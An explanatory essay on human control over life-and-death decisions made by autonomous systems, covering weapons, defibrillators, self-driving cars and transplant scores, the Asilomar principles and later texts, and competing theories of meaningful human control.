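# Human Control over Life-and-Death Decisions Made by Autonomous Systems

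## What does it mean for a machine to make a life-and-death decision?

An autonomous system is a machine that, once someone activates it, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Most are mundane. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counts anti-lock brakes and air bags among the autonomous functions of an ordinary car. A small share of autonomous systems act in situations where someone may die. Weapons that find their own targets get most of the attention, and governments have debated them for over a decade. Self-driving cars, defibrillators and scores that rank patients for scarce treatment raise similar issues.

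People choose to use all of these systems. A navy buys a gun that can fire by itself, and an officer switches it to that mode; a transplant authority adopts a formula. In making this choice, called delegation, a person or an institution lets a system settle a whole class of decisions. The individual cases come later, sometimes decades later, as when a landmine outlasts its war.

### Which decision does the machine make?

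The word "decision" causes much confusion here. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, insists in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (first published in October 2025) that it is always a human who decides to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, seems to hold the opposite view. Its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) says that an autonomous weapon takes over a human's task of deciding that a particular target will be hit.

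The two statements are compatible because they concern different decisions. A commander decides to send the weapon out, and the weapon's sensors and software determine which vehicle it strikes. A machine makes a life-and-death decision, in the relevant sense, when its processing determines what happens to a particular individual and no person considers that individual's case before the result takes effect. The machine does not have to understand what it is doing. CNAS gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which played chess on its own without self-awareness.

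People often confuse a machine making a life-and-death decision with two other arrangements. In the first, people set a rule in advance that already identifies the specific case. If planners program a cruise missile with a bunker's coordinates, the missile steers itself, but the planners chose the bunker. In the second, the machine makes a recommendation and a person decides. For example, software flags a building as a probable command post, and an officer orders or refuses the strike.

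Machines follow rules that people wrote, so their choices are partly fixed in advance. But the people who write "strike anything that looks like this kind of truck" do not know which trucks will turn up or who will be driving them, so the machine selects the particular targets. A machine's recommendation can also amount to a decision if an officer approves every flagged building without looking, whatever the written procedure.

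### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials usually describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 report for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Three terms are now standard. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the individual action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

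Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, applied these terms to robotic weapons, but it counts a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a difference. The US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input once activated, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. A well-supervised gun may therefore be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition without being "fully autonomous" under Human Rights Watch's.

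A deeper problem with the loop is that its boundaries are a matter of choice. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who would like the Pentagon to drop the phrase, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. If the loop covers all of driving, including steering and setting the cruise control, the driver is in the loop. If it covers only the regulation of speed and following distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. Scharre and Horowitz avoid much of this problem by asking which task the machine performs. They treat that question separately from how the person and the machine share command and how complex the machine is. Complexity doesn't determine whether a machine needs a person's approval, since sophisticated software may have to wait for it and a very crude device may not.

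The same hardware can also fit more than one category. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed the drones as able to run a whole mission under supervision, with an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. The drones' autonomy depends on the user's policy as much as on the engineering.

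### Six examples

The landmine is the simplest case. A soldier decides where to lay it and, by picking the model, roughly what will set it off. A switch then detonates it, whether an infantryman triggers it next week or a farmer does in ten years. Scharre and Horowitz compare the mine to a toaster, since both run on simple mechanical switches with nobody in the loop after activation and differ only in their task. The ICRC classes mines that their victims set off as rudimentary autonomous weapons and contrasts them with command-detonated mines, which a person triggers.

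An automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall of a railway station or gym, uses a similarly narrow rule to save someone. The rescuer decides to use it and sticks the pads on the patient's chest. The device then reads the heart's electrical rhythm and determines whether a shock could help. In the common semi-automatic version, the rescuer must press a button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the device has found a suitable rhythm. The rescuer can therefore withhold a shock but cannot order one. A fully automatic version gives a spoken warning and delivers the shock itself. The device makes the medical judgement in both versions, and requiring a button press only puts the rescuer in the loop instead of on it.

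The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file describes the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre ship's gun first installed in 1980. By itself, the gun searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them. The crew of such a gun decides when to enable the automatic mode, watches, and can shut the gun down. By Scharre and Horowitz's count in 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a similar supervised mode, for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists the conditions for supervision as awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a way to do so. The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, which lasts about twenty seconds, so an operator can stop the gun but can hardly weigh up each engagement.

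A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. The operator chooses the area, the period and a target profile, which is a general description of what to attack. The munition's sensors and software determine which object fits that description. Weapons that do this are older than current AI. Just Security notes that from the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy could detect enemy radar emitters and destroy them on its own. A more recent Russian model, the V2U, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator.

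Reports of such weapons need careful reading. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, writing in Asia Times, cite a New York Times account of a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. People had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and on the approach an AI system picked the precise target, probably the propane tanks. They did delegate part of the targeting decision to the AI system, but a smaller part than with the V2U, because they had already chosen the place.

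The passenger in a self-driving car picks the destination. The car stops, goes and changes lanes on its own, and perhaps chooses the route. Its makers decide beforehand how cautiously it should respond to an uncertain shape at the roadside, and the car then determines whether to brake for a particular shape. Unlike the munition, it has no target. Any death is a by-product of a trip that nobody meant to be dangerous, which is one reason to be careful about applying arguments about weapons to cars.

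A score that ranks patients takes no physical action. Doctors and officials choose what the score measures, such as the risk of dying soon without a transplant, and software applies the formula to each patient's test results. If a clinician reads the ranking and may depart from it, it is a recommendation. If the organ goes automatically to the top-ranked patient, the calculation determines who receives it, although with a short published formula it is fair to say that people made the decision when they agreed on the formula. That is harder to say of a model that learned its weights from old records, because nobody chose how much each fact about a patient should matter.

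### Why the user may not know who will be struck

In the ICRC's account of autonomous weapons, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar emissions. Software compares the readings with a target profile, and the weapon applies force when they match. Something in the surroundings therefore triggers the weapon, and the user cannot determine in advance which person or object will do so, or exactly where and when. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a group that works on weapons law, contrasts a commander who stipulates "where and when" force should occur with a system that applies force to a "what".

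The user's uncertainty about what the weapon will attack grows with the size of the area, the length of the operation and the amount of other traffic. There is little uncertainty when an operator activates a weapon for one hour over empty sea, against the sonar signature of one class of submarine. In an example from the ICRC, soldiers have taken over utility trucks, and a target profile that fits those trucks also fits similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The problem is worse when the targets are people. A soldier who puts down a rifle to surrender and one who is about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor, although the law protects the first and permits an attack on the second.

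Machine learning adds a difficulty when the user cannot explain or predict the system's output, or when the way the system works changes after launch. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

How common autonomous weapons are depends on the definition. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that they generally did not yet exist, and that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. The ICRC's definition includes many existing weapons, such as mines and ships' guns. It excludes software that only helps a person decide, and weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target someone has already chosen. Even under this broad definition, the ICRC finds that current use is mostly limited. The targets are typically missiles, radars and warships, civilians are usually absent, and a human operator supervises almost all of the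 systems in real time, with mines the major exception. The ICRC is concerned that militaries are loosening these limits.

### The duties that stay with people

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets the legal background for all use of weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly:

- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives.
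- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack obliges those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, to keep civilian harm to a minimum, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

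Precautions in attack, the last of these rules, is different from the precautionary principle, despite the similar name. It is a binding duty that applies to particular military operations. The precautionary principle has a separate origin and applies to technologies and policies in general. It is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proven the harm. A commander can take every feasible precaution when using a weapon that some versions of the precautionary principle would have kept out of the arsenal.

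The ICRC reads these rules as binding human beings, who cannot pass the legal judgement to a machine. A gunner judges the target in front of the gun, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes between activation and each strike.

### What human control costs

Militaries have reasons to accept this. CNAS lists speed first, since a salvo of rockets can overwhelm human operators. The second reason is jamming, which can cut an unmanned aircraft off from the person who would approve its targets. The third is fear that a rival will build such weapons anyway. Keeping a person in the loop is not always difficult. CNAS estimates that a link no faster than a 1990s dial-up modem would let a human authorise targets of opportunity. But when a missile is seconds away from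 a ship, waiting for approval could mean losing the ship.

Elsewhere, human control would have other drawbacks, such as the salaries of the people who check the machine's decisions and the delay while they do so. If a machine turns out to make fewer fatal mistakes than the person it replaces, keeping a person in charge would also mean more deaths. Those who want meaningful human control, meaning control good enough to keep people morally in charge and answerable, therefore need to explain what could justify the added expense, delay or deaths.

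## What do the Asilomar principles say about human control, and how are they read?

The Asilomar AI Principles are among the earliest and best-known statements about who should control AI. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. Two of the 23 principles, one on delegation and one on weapons, bear on life-and-death decisions by machines. Each is a single sentence, and readers disagree about whether the one on delegation allows a machine to choose whom to kill.

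### How the principles came about

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and dangers, then merged those that overlapped. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees and revised the list in response. At Asilomar, small groups added principles, improved others and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants how far they supported each version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants.

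A threshold that high favours wording that few people object to. A sentence forbidding machines to kill, or one allowing it, would have failed if slightly more than a tenth of the attendees had objected. FLI's Ariel Conn later interviewed researchers about individual principles. In Conn's *Joshua Greene Interview* (2017), Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement, said the drafters had to be general enough to get agreement and specific enough to avoid saying nothing.

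The vote also reflected only the opinions of people at the conference. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, recalled participants from industry, universities, charities, the US government and the UN. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot easily learn who argued for which version.

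### The two sentences

Principle 16 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), Human Control, reads "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems ..." Principle 18, AI Arms Race, reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

Neither sentence contains the phrase "meaningful human control" or forbids anyone to delegate any decision. Principle 18 is about a race, so a country that built such weapons without a rival would not obviously breach it. The drafters almost certainly knew of stronger language, because a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Toby Walsh, who led that letter, also signed the principles. FLI's account of the drafting does not explain why the phrase is missing, and the omission alone doesn't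 prove that the conference rejected it.

Principle 16 also doesn't specify which humans should choose. They could be the engineers, the buyer, the officer on the spot or a parliament, and they need not include the people whose lives are at stake. Under Principle 8, any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit, but the principles set no matching requirement for a weapon that selects a target.

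One case shows how the readings differ. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at dawn and authorises it to find and attack crewed air-defence vehicles in an area ten kilometres square until dusk. The commander knows roughly how the weapon works and wants those vehicles destroyed. The weapon will carry out each strike without further human approval.

### Choosing what to delegate

On the procedural reading, principle 16 only requires that people choose which decisions machines make, so they may choose to delegate killing. Greene read it this way, saying that people don't mind machines making decisions but want to have made the choice to let them. He gave the example of a walking robot whose controller doesn't set the angle of every joint but has accepted that the robot will place its own feet, as long as this doesn't conflict with a higher command. The commander also complies on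 this reading, because the choice to delegate was deliberate and the objective is human.

However, Greene doubted that anything could break the rule, because people make AI systems and so have in some sense delegated every decision those systems take. He answered that the principle concerns conscious choices, which does rule some things out. The officer who approves every building the software flags has handed over the decision without choosing to. The same would be true of the commander if the manufacturer had widened the munition's target profile in an update without telling anyone.

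Conn asked whether the company makes this choice when it designs the product, so that the buyer accepts it implicitly. Greene thought the principle applied to both producers and consumers. Ideally, he said, nobody would face "unknown unknowns" about what a machine is deciding. By that standard, it is acceptable for the commander not to know which vehicle the munition will hit, because the commander is aware of not knowing. The standard would not be met if no one had noticed that the target profile also fit a common type of mobile crane.

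Greene also raised a harder question, which is how anyone can delegate anything to a flexible machine without delegating everything. An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money, because the employer relies on assumptions they share. The commander's order also leaves much unsaid, such as that the weapon should spare a vehicle parked against a school wall, or stop if a ceasefire begins at noon. A human gunner could fill in much of this. With the munition, either someone has foreseen the situation and provided for it, or the machine's response is part of what the commander delegated. Greene liked the spirit of the principle but expected it to become especially hard to implement as AI systems grew more open-ended.

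In Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), Yampolskiy argued that people had in many ways already surrendered control, citing stock trading, power plants and traffic lights. He said, without giving a source, that AI makes over 85% of stock trades. He also said that people are too slow to intervene in ultrafast events, which occur in algorithmic trading and increasingly with military drones, and that they cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. On the procedural reading, none of this breaches principle 16, since somebody chose to install the systems. But the choice of whether to delegate means less when refusing would be foolish, as it would be for a navy that is free to switch off its automatic guns but whose ships cannot survive a missile attack without them.

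Yampolskiy was content for machines to decide as long as they decided as people would with more intelligence, data and time. He wanted people to be able to intervene when the machines' decisions differed from that standard. He added that identifying those cases is the unsolved problem of value alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to match human values. His test is therefore hard to apply to the munition before launch.

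### Decisions that people must keep

On the substantive reading, some decisions must never be delegated to machines, even deliberately. The Future of Life Institute took this position the following year in its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which says that nobody should ever leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. The pledge argues on moral grounds that machines should not make life-taking decisions for which other people, or nobody, will be culpable. It also makes the practical argument that weapons which select and attack targets without human intervention would destabilise every country and make violence and oppression easier.

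The commander appears to violate the pledge, because the munition determines which crew dies. A defender could reply that a human made the decision to take human life by giving the order at dawn. The pledge is plainly meant to exclude this reply, since it describes the weapons it opposes as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". The reply is much stronger under Principle 16, which includes no such description.

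Supporters of the substantive reading can point to principle 11, under which AI systems should be compatible with human dignity. If being killed on a machine's selection violates a person's dignity, principles 11 and 16 together would rule out the munition. The drafters did not supply that premise about dignity. The pledge is also weak evidence of what principle 16 means, because it shows what FLI and the signatories believed in 2018, while the Asilomar attendees had voted on a different and milder sentence. A pledge would also have been less necessary if principle 16 had already reserved decisions to kill for humans.

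A more recent text supports the same reading. According to Hardin (2026), a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures, progressive organisations and AI experts ratified *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in New Orleans in March 2026. It repeats the main clause of principle 16 almost word for word under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", but omits the phrase about human-chosen objectives. A separate clause, "Meaningful Human Control", covers people's authority and capacity. Its drafters evidently thought that choosing to delegate and having meaningful control were different enough to need separate clauses.

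### Control that depends on the case

Several of the people Conn interviewed instead wanted the amount of human control to vary, but they disagreed about what it should depend on.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought the need for human control should depend on the kind of decision. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he declined to say that people must always have meaningful control of everything they do. He compared a driver who swerves by reflex and hits another car with a self-driving car that does the same. Few people would blame the driver, who had no time to think. The self-driving car's response was fixed beforehand by its programming or training, so the injury begins to look premeditated, which makes a large difference in law. Lin argued that removing human control can change the moral character of an act even if the outcome is the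 same, and can leave it unclear who is responsible.

In Conn's *John C. Havens Interview* (2017), John Havens, who then ran an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineers' association IEEE, said that people should stay in the loop until systems can show that leaving people out does good "more often than not". Taken literally, that is a low standard for a weapon, since one that did good 51 times in 100 would meet it. Conn had asked whether a pilot should still be free to make a bad decision if an aircraft's automatic systems fly better than some pilots, or whether the aircraft should take over. Havens kept to "humans delegating first" and called for continued training.

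Havens also saw a danger in the obvious compromise of having a person supervise the system. He said the riskiest arrangement is to tell people to sit and watch a system that works 99% of the time. Even well-trained people may wait six hours or six weeks before anything goes wrong, and Conn cites research that they then struggle to refocus. Giving the commander's munition a supervisor with a stop button would create this situation, because it would put a person on the loop from dawn to dusk. How much a supervisor adds is an empirical question with its own literature.

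Under the conditional reading, whether the munition is acceptable therefore depends on the circumstances. Over a desert with no civilians, with a well-tested weapon and an officer who clearly answers for the result, both men's conditions might hold. Over a town they probably would not. A weapon could also meet one condition but not the other, because even one with an excellent record may leave nobody clearly responsible for the rare disaster. For some systems, a record may be impossible to establish. In Conn's *Susan Schneider Interview* (2017), the philosopher Susan Schneider said it was already hard to understand why a deep-learning system had decided as it did. She did not know how people could come to trust a system vastly more intelligent than they are, since the usual methods of verification seem to fail.

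The procedural reading fits the words of principle 16 best of the three. Lin and Havens offered advice on how to make the choice that the principle leaves to people. The substantive reading removes some of that choice and has to rely on other texts to do so.

### From choosing to keeping: later texts

In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) stayed close to the procedural reading. They compared 47 principles from six sets of AI principles, including Asilomar's. They found that most of the content fitted four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability. They placed the Asilomar sentence under autonomy, which they interpreted as the power to choose which decisions to make oneself. In their "decide-to-delegate" model, people always keep this power. They may cede other decisions when there is a strong enough reason,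 such as efficacy, but should in principle be able to take them back.

The munition meets that last condition if it can receive an order to return, and on this model the delegation is then acceptable, provided the commander has a good enough reason for it. If the munition flies out of radio contact, the commander cannot change the decision until dusk. Floridi and his co-authors also warned of the opposite mistake, that fear of AI could lead societies to underuse it and lose its benefits.

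The idea of autonomy borrowed from medicine fits slightly awkwardly here. In medical ethics, autonomy protects the patient, who decides about their own body. When a commander delegates targeting, the model protects the commander's autonomy, and the crew in the vehicle have no say either way. One of the six texts, from a House of Lords committee, considered the people AI might harm. The committee wanted AI never to be given the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings, which is a substantive limit of a kind that principle 16 lacks.

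UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, went further in its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) than FLI had in 2017. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the text in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" when a decision's effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, or when it may involve life and death. Paragraph 36 begins by accepting, much as Floridi and colleagues did, that people may rely on AI for reasons of efficacy and that ceding control "in limited contexts" remains a human decision. It ends: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

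Paragraph 26 is stricter than paragraph 36. It has no exceptions and covers much more than killing. Read literally, it would count against the fully automatic defibrillator, which does not wait for a button press. The words "as a rule" in paragraph 36 leave room for such a device, although UNESCO does not list the exceptions or give a test for them. Paragraph 11 adds that the principles may conflict in practice and that people should then assess the context, with proportionality and human rights in mind. A government that wanted to keep its automatic ship's guns could cite these clauses in their defense.

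Whether the munition complies depends on the meaning of "final". The commander makes a determination at dawn, before the weapon has found anyone, but the weapon makes the last one before each strike. On the natural reading, the munition therefore fails paragraph 26. It also fails paragraph 36 unless the commander's government claims an exception. But neither paragraph mentions weapons, and UNESCO limits the Recommendation to matters within its own mandate, so a defence ministry might answer that the Recommendation was never meant for battlefields.

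Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In a passage on war quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), he wrote that nobody may hand "the decision to use lethal force" over to "opaque or automated processes", and that the decision must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". This is the substantive reading without UNESCO's "as a rule", but it covers only lethal force and gives no guidance on a formula that ranks transplant patients.

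The adjectives require more than a ban on machines that fire by themselves. An officer who approves every name on a target list from software that nobody can explain may still be leaving the decision to an opaque process. "Self-aware" seems to exclude approval by habit. "The decision to use lethal force" could still mean either launching a weapon or choosing its victim, so the commander could try the same defence as before. The US Catholic bishops' conference leaves little room for that defence. The munition uses AI to identify, locate and kill people without human operational intervention, and the conference's guide to the encyclical describes weapons that do this as a grave development.

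### What force do voluntary texts have?

None of these texts would legally bind the commander. Greene said that the Asilomar principles are not legally binding. UNESCO recommends that member states apply the provisions of its text "on a voluntary basis". An encyclical is among the most significant documents a pope can issue and gives authoritative guidance on Church doctrine, according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*. It carries weight with Catholics, some of whom command troops or write defence budgets, but places no legal duty on a state.

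Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, complained in Conn's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2017) that principle 18 had no "operational form", which he thought was a worse problem than its being voluntary. Each side in a race can say that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that there would be no race if the other side relaxed. Principle 16 has a similar weakness on the procedural reading, since nearly every government that fields an autonomous weapon can truthfully say that it chose to.

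Greene argued that 2017 was a good time to agree on the principles because nobody yet knew which company or country would end up with the most powerful AI, so people could settle on fair rules before they had a selfish interest in breaking them. He compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The argument is better suited to sharing the benefits of AI, which was Greene's main subject, than to weapons, because militaries already had automatic guns and radar-hunting munitions in 2017 and knew who stood to gain from them.

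The Asilomar principles have clearly influenced other texts. Floridi and colleagues drew on the list, and the 2026 declaration reuses the list's sentence on control. A resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023, which LegiScan reproduces, recites all 23 principles. This is some evidence that the principles have shaped how people talk about delegation, but it does not show that any military has changed a weapon because of them. The 2018 pledge works more directly, but only on people who signed it. They promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, so an engineer who signed and then joined such a project would be breaking a public promise.

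Lin told Conn that norms and principles are much better than nothing, but that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they are the main line of defence. The Future of Life Institute takes a similar view in *FLI's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. It calls agreed principles a welcome first step but insufficient to govern AI, and argues for moving beyond soft law, with autonomous weapons as a high priority.

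## What makes human control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control", which the 2015 open letter used, began as a reply to the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, promised that weapons systems would always operate under human control. That April, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) called for an international legal duty to keep individual attacks under *meaningful* human control. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Article 36 helped found, the paper described British doctrine as confused and asked for enough detail to keep it from being meaningless.

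In a Commons debate that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated the promise but added that some defensive systems could already operate in automatic mode, with a person always involved in setting the parameters. The promise therefore excluded little, since a gun that picks its own targets would count as under human control if someone had configured it.

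*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes three requirements for meaningful human control from a paper by Article 36. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

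Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to work out what kind of control they require. The choice of adjective was never important, and the advocacy group Article 36 accepted that "significant", "proper" or "necessary" would do as well. The Pentagon prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

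### The person with the button

Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for the states that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, describes an example that later writers kept returning to. A person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, and has no other information. The weapon cannot fire without this person, so a human is formally in the loop, but a wire between the light and the weapon would do the same job. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) calls such a person a rubber stamp, and probably a legal and moral scapegoat when something goes wrong.

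Horowitz and Scharre show that neither the machine supplying all the information nor the lack of time to think fully explains why a person lacks meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. The pilot is still in control, because he or she combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether to fire, whereas the person with the button has no grounds for ever refusing to press it.

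Two imaginary deployments help show what each theory of control adds to this. In the first, a warship has an automatic gun. The captain limits the speed, height and direction of the objects it may fire at, and switches it on when a missile attack is likely. The gun fires at whatever fits its target profile, while an operator watches a screen and can stop it. In the second, an army installs the same software on armed robots and sends them into a town overnight to hunt enemy fighters. The target profile is now an upright figure carrying something as long as a rifle. An operator again watches a screen and can stop the robots, so a person is on the loop in both deployments.

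### Informed decisions about the use of a weapon

Horowitz and Scharre built their definition from the way armed forces already use weapons. They were reacting partly to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots. In 2014 it had demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody has had perfect awareness of a target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A definition that outlaws the sling, they argued, doesn't capture what is new about autonomy. They proposed three components:

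- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

No single person has to know everything for human control to be meaningful. For example, a pilot who bombs a target relies on the planners who chose it, and each is responsible for their own part.

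The ship's gun is under meaningful human control, and Horowitz and Scharre say the same of such systems in general, because people set the rules of engagement and supervise them. This judgment is a little too optimistic, since their own example of an error for which nobody might be held accountable involves an air-defence system, the American Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq War and killed the pilots.

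The town robots fail the test for meaningful control because the officer who sends them out doesn't know whether a figure with a long object will be a fighter, a farmer with a hoe or somebody on crutches, and testing the software against missiles doesn't show whether it can tell them apart. The robots might pass if the army had evacuated every civilian, retested the software on people and retrained its officers, since none of the components of meaningful control requires a human to consider each victim.

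Roff and Moyes are stricter on this point and want control at three stages. Before a war, designers must make the technology predictable, reliable and transparent, and armies must train people to use it. During an attack, the user needs accurate information on the aim, the technology and the surroundings, and someone must act while that information is still current. Afterwards, there must be a way to hold people to account, which also affects how they behave beforehand. "Timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another machine may intervene.

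Roff and Moyes argue that the law of armed conflict requires human legal judgement for each attack, at the tactical level, so a general's order for a whole campaign isn't enough. A weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. The town robots clearly violate this, because they would go from street to street shooting different people on one order given at dusk. The gun complies if a volley of missiles and the gun's fire against it count as a single attack.

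That "if" matters because the law does not set how far an attack may extend in space or time. An army could call the whole night in the town a single attack. Roff and Moyes anticipate this and say that a requirement of meaningful human control should counteract it, but they concede that where to draw the line is a political decision.

### From responsible people to responsible use of machines

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start by asking what makes people responsible for anything they do. They draw on compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible even if ordinary causes fully explain their behaviour. In an influential compatibilist theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a responsible person has "guidance control" over an action, which requires two conditions to be met.

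The process that produces the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a broad enough range of situations it would recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help in the street may know that she should go out but be unable to. People excuse her because her decision-making fails this test.

The process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed man may reason well, but from convictions that somebody else planted. By contrast, a woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, knowing the result is random, has made the coin part of how she decides and remains responsible for the outcome.

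Relying on the coin already comes close to delegating a decision to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that when people act through an autonomous system, its sensors and software become part of the process that leads to the action. The two tests should therefore apply to the people and the equipment together. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Meaningful human control requires both.

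**Tracking.** The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a weapon is approaching a building where there may be children. It tracks that fact if two conditionals hold:

- If children were present, the system would register that they were.
- If no children were present, it would not register any.

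A system's past accuracy isn't enough, because it may have reached the right answers using the wrong features. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot operating in a town might similarly rely on coats to identify fighters if it had learned to recognise them from winter footage.

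The system must track moral reasons as well as facts, so that it would hold fire if the relevant people had good reason to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons these are or how reliable the tracking must be. The reasons may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as the operator, and the reliability required depends on the purpose. Two people can therefore accept the condition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

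Responsibility for an outcome can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but people still blame the driver for choosing to drink before driving. With a complex machine, responsibility may trace back to someone else. A pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in an emergency has relied on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and one of them may be at fault.

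The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for those effects.

### Why a system with no operator can pass

Neither condition requires anyone to watch a screen. Suppose the navy removes the operator from the ship's gun. Far out at sea, with no other traffic, nearly anything fast and low that heads for the ship is a missile, so the gun responds to the facts that matter and does what the crew has reason to want. The captain knows its limits and accepts responsibility for switching it on. The gun can then be under meaningful human control with nobody in or on the loop, though this depends in large part on the sea being empty. Santoni de Sio and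 van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A city could keep such cars under control by giving cars and cyclists separate lanes.

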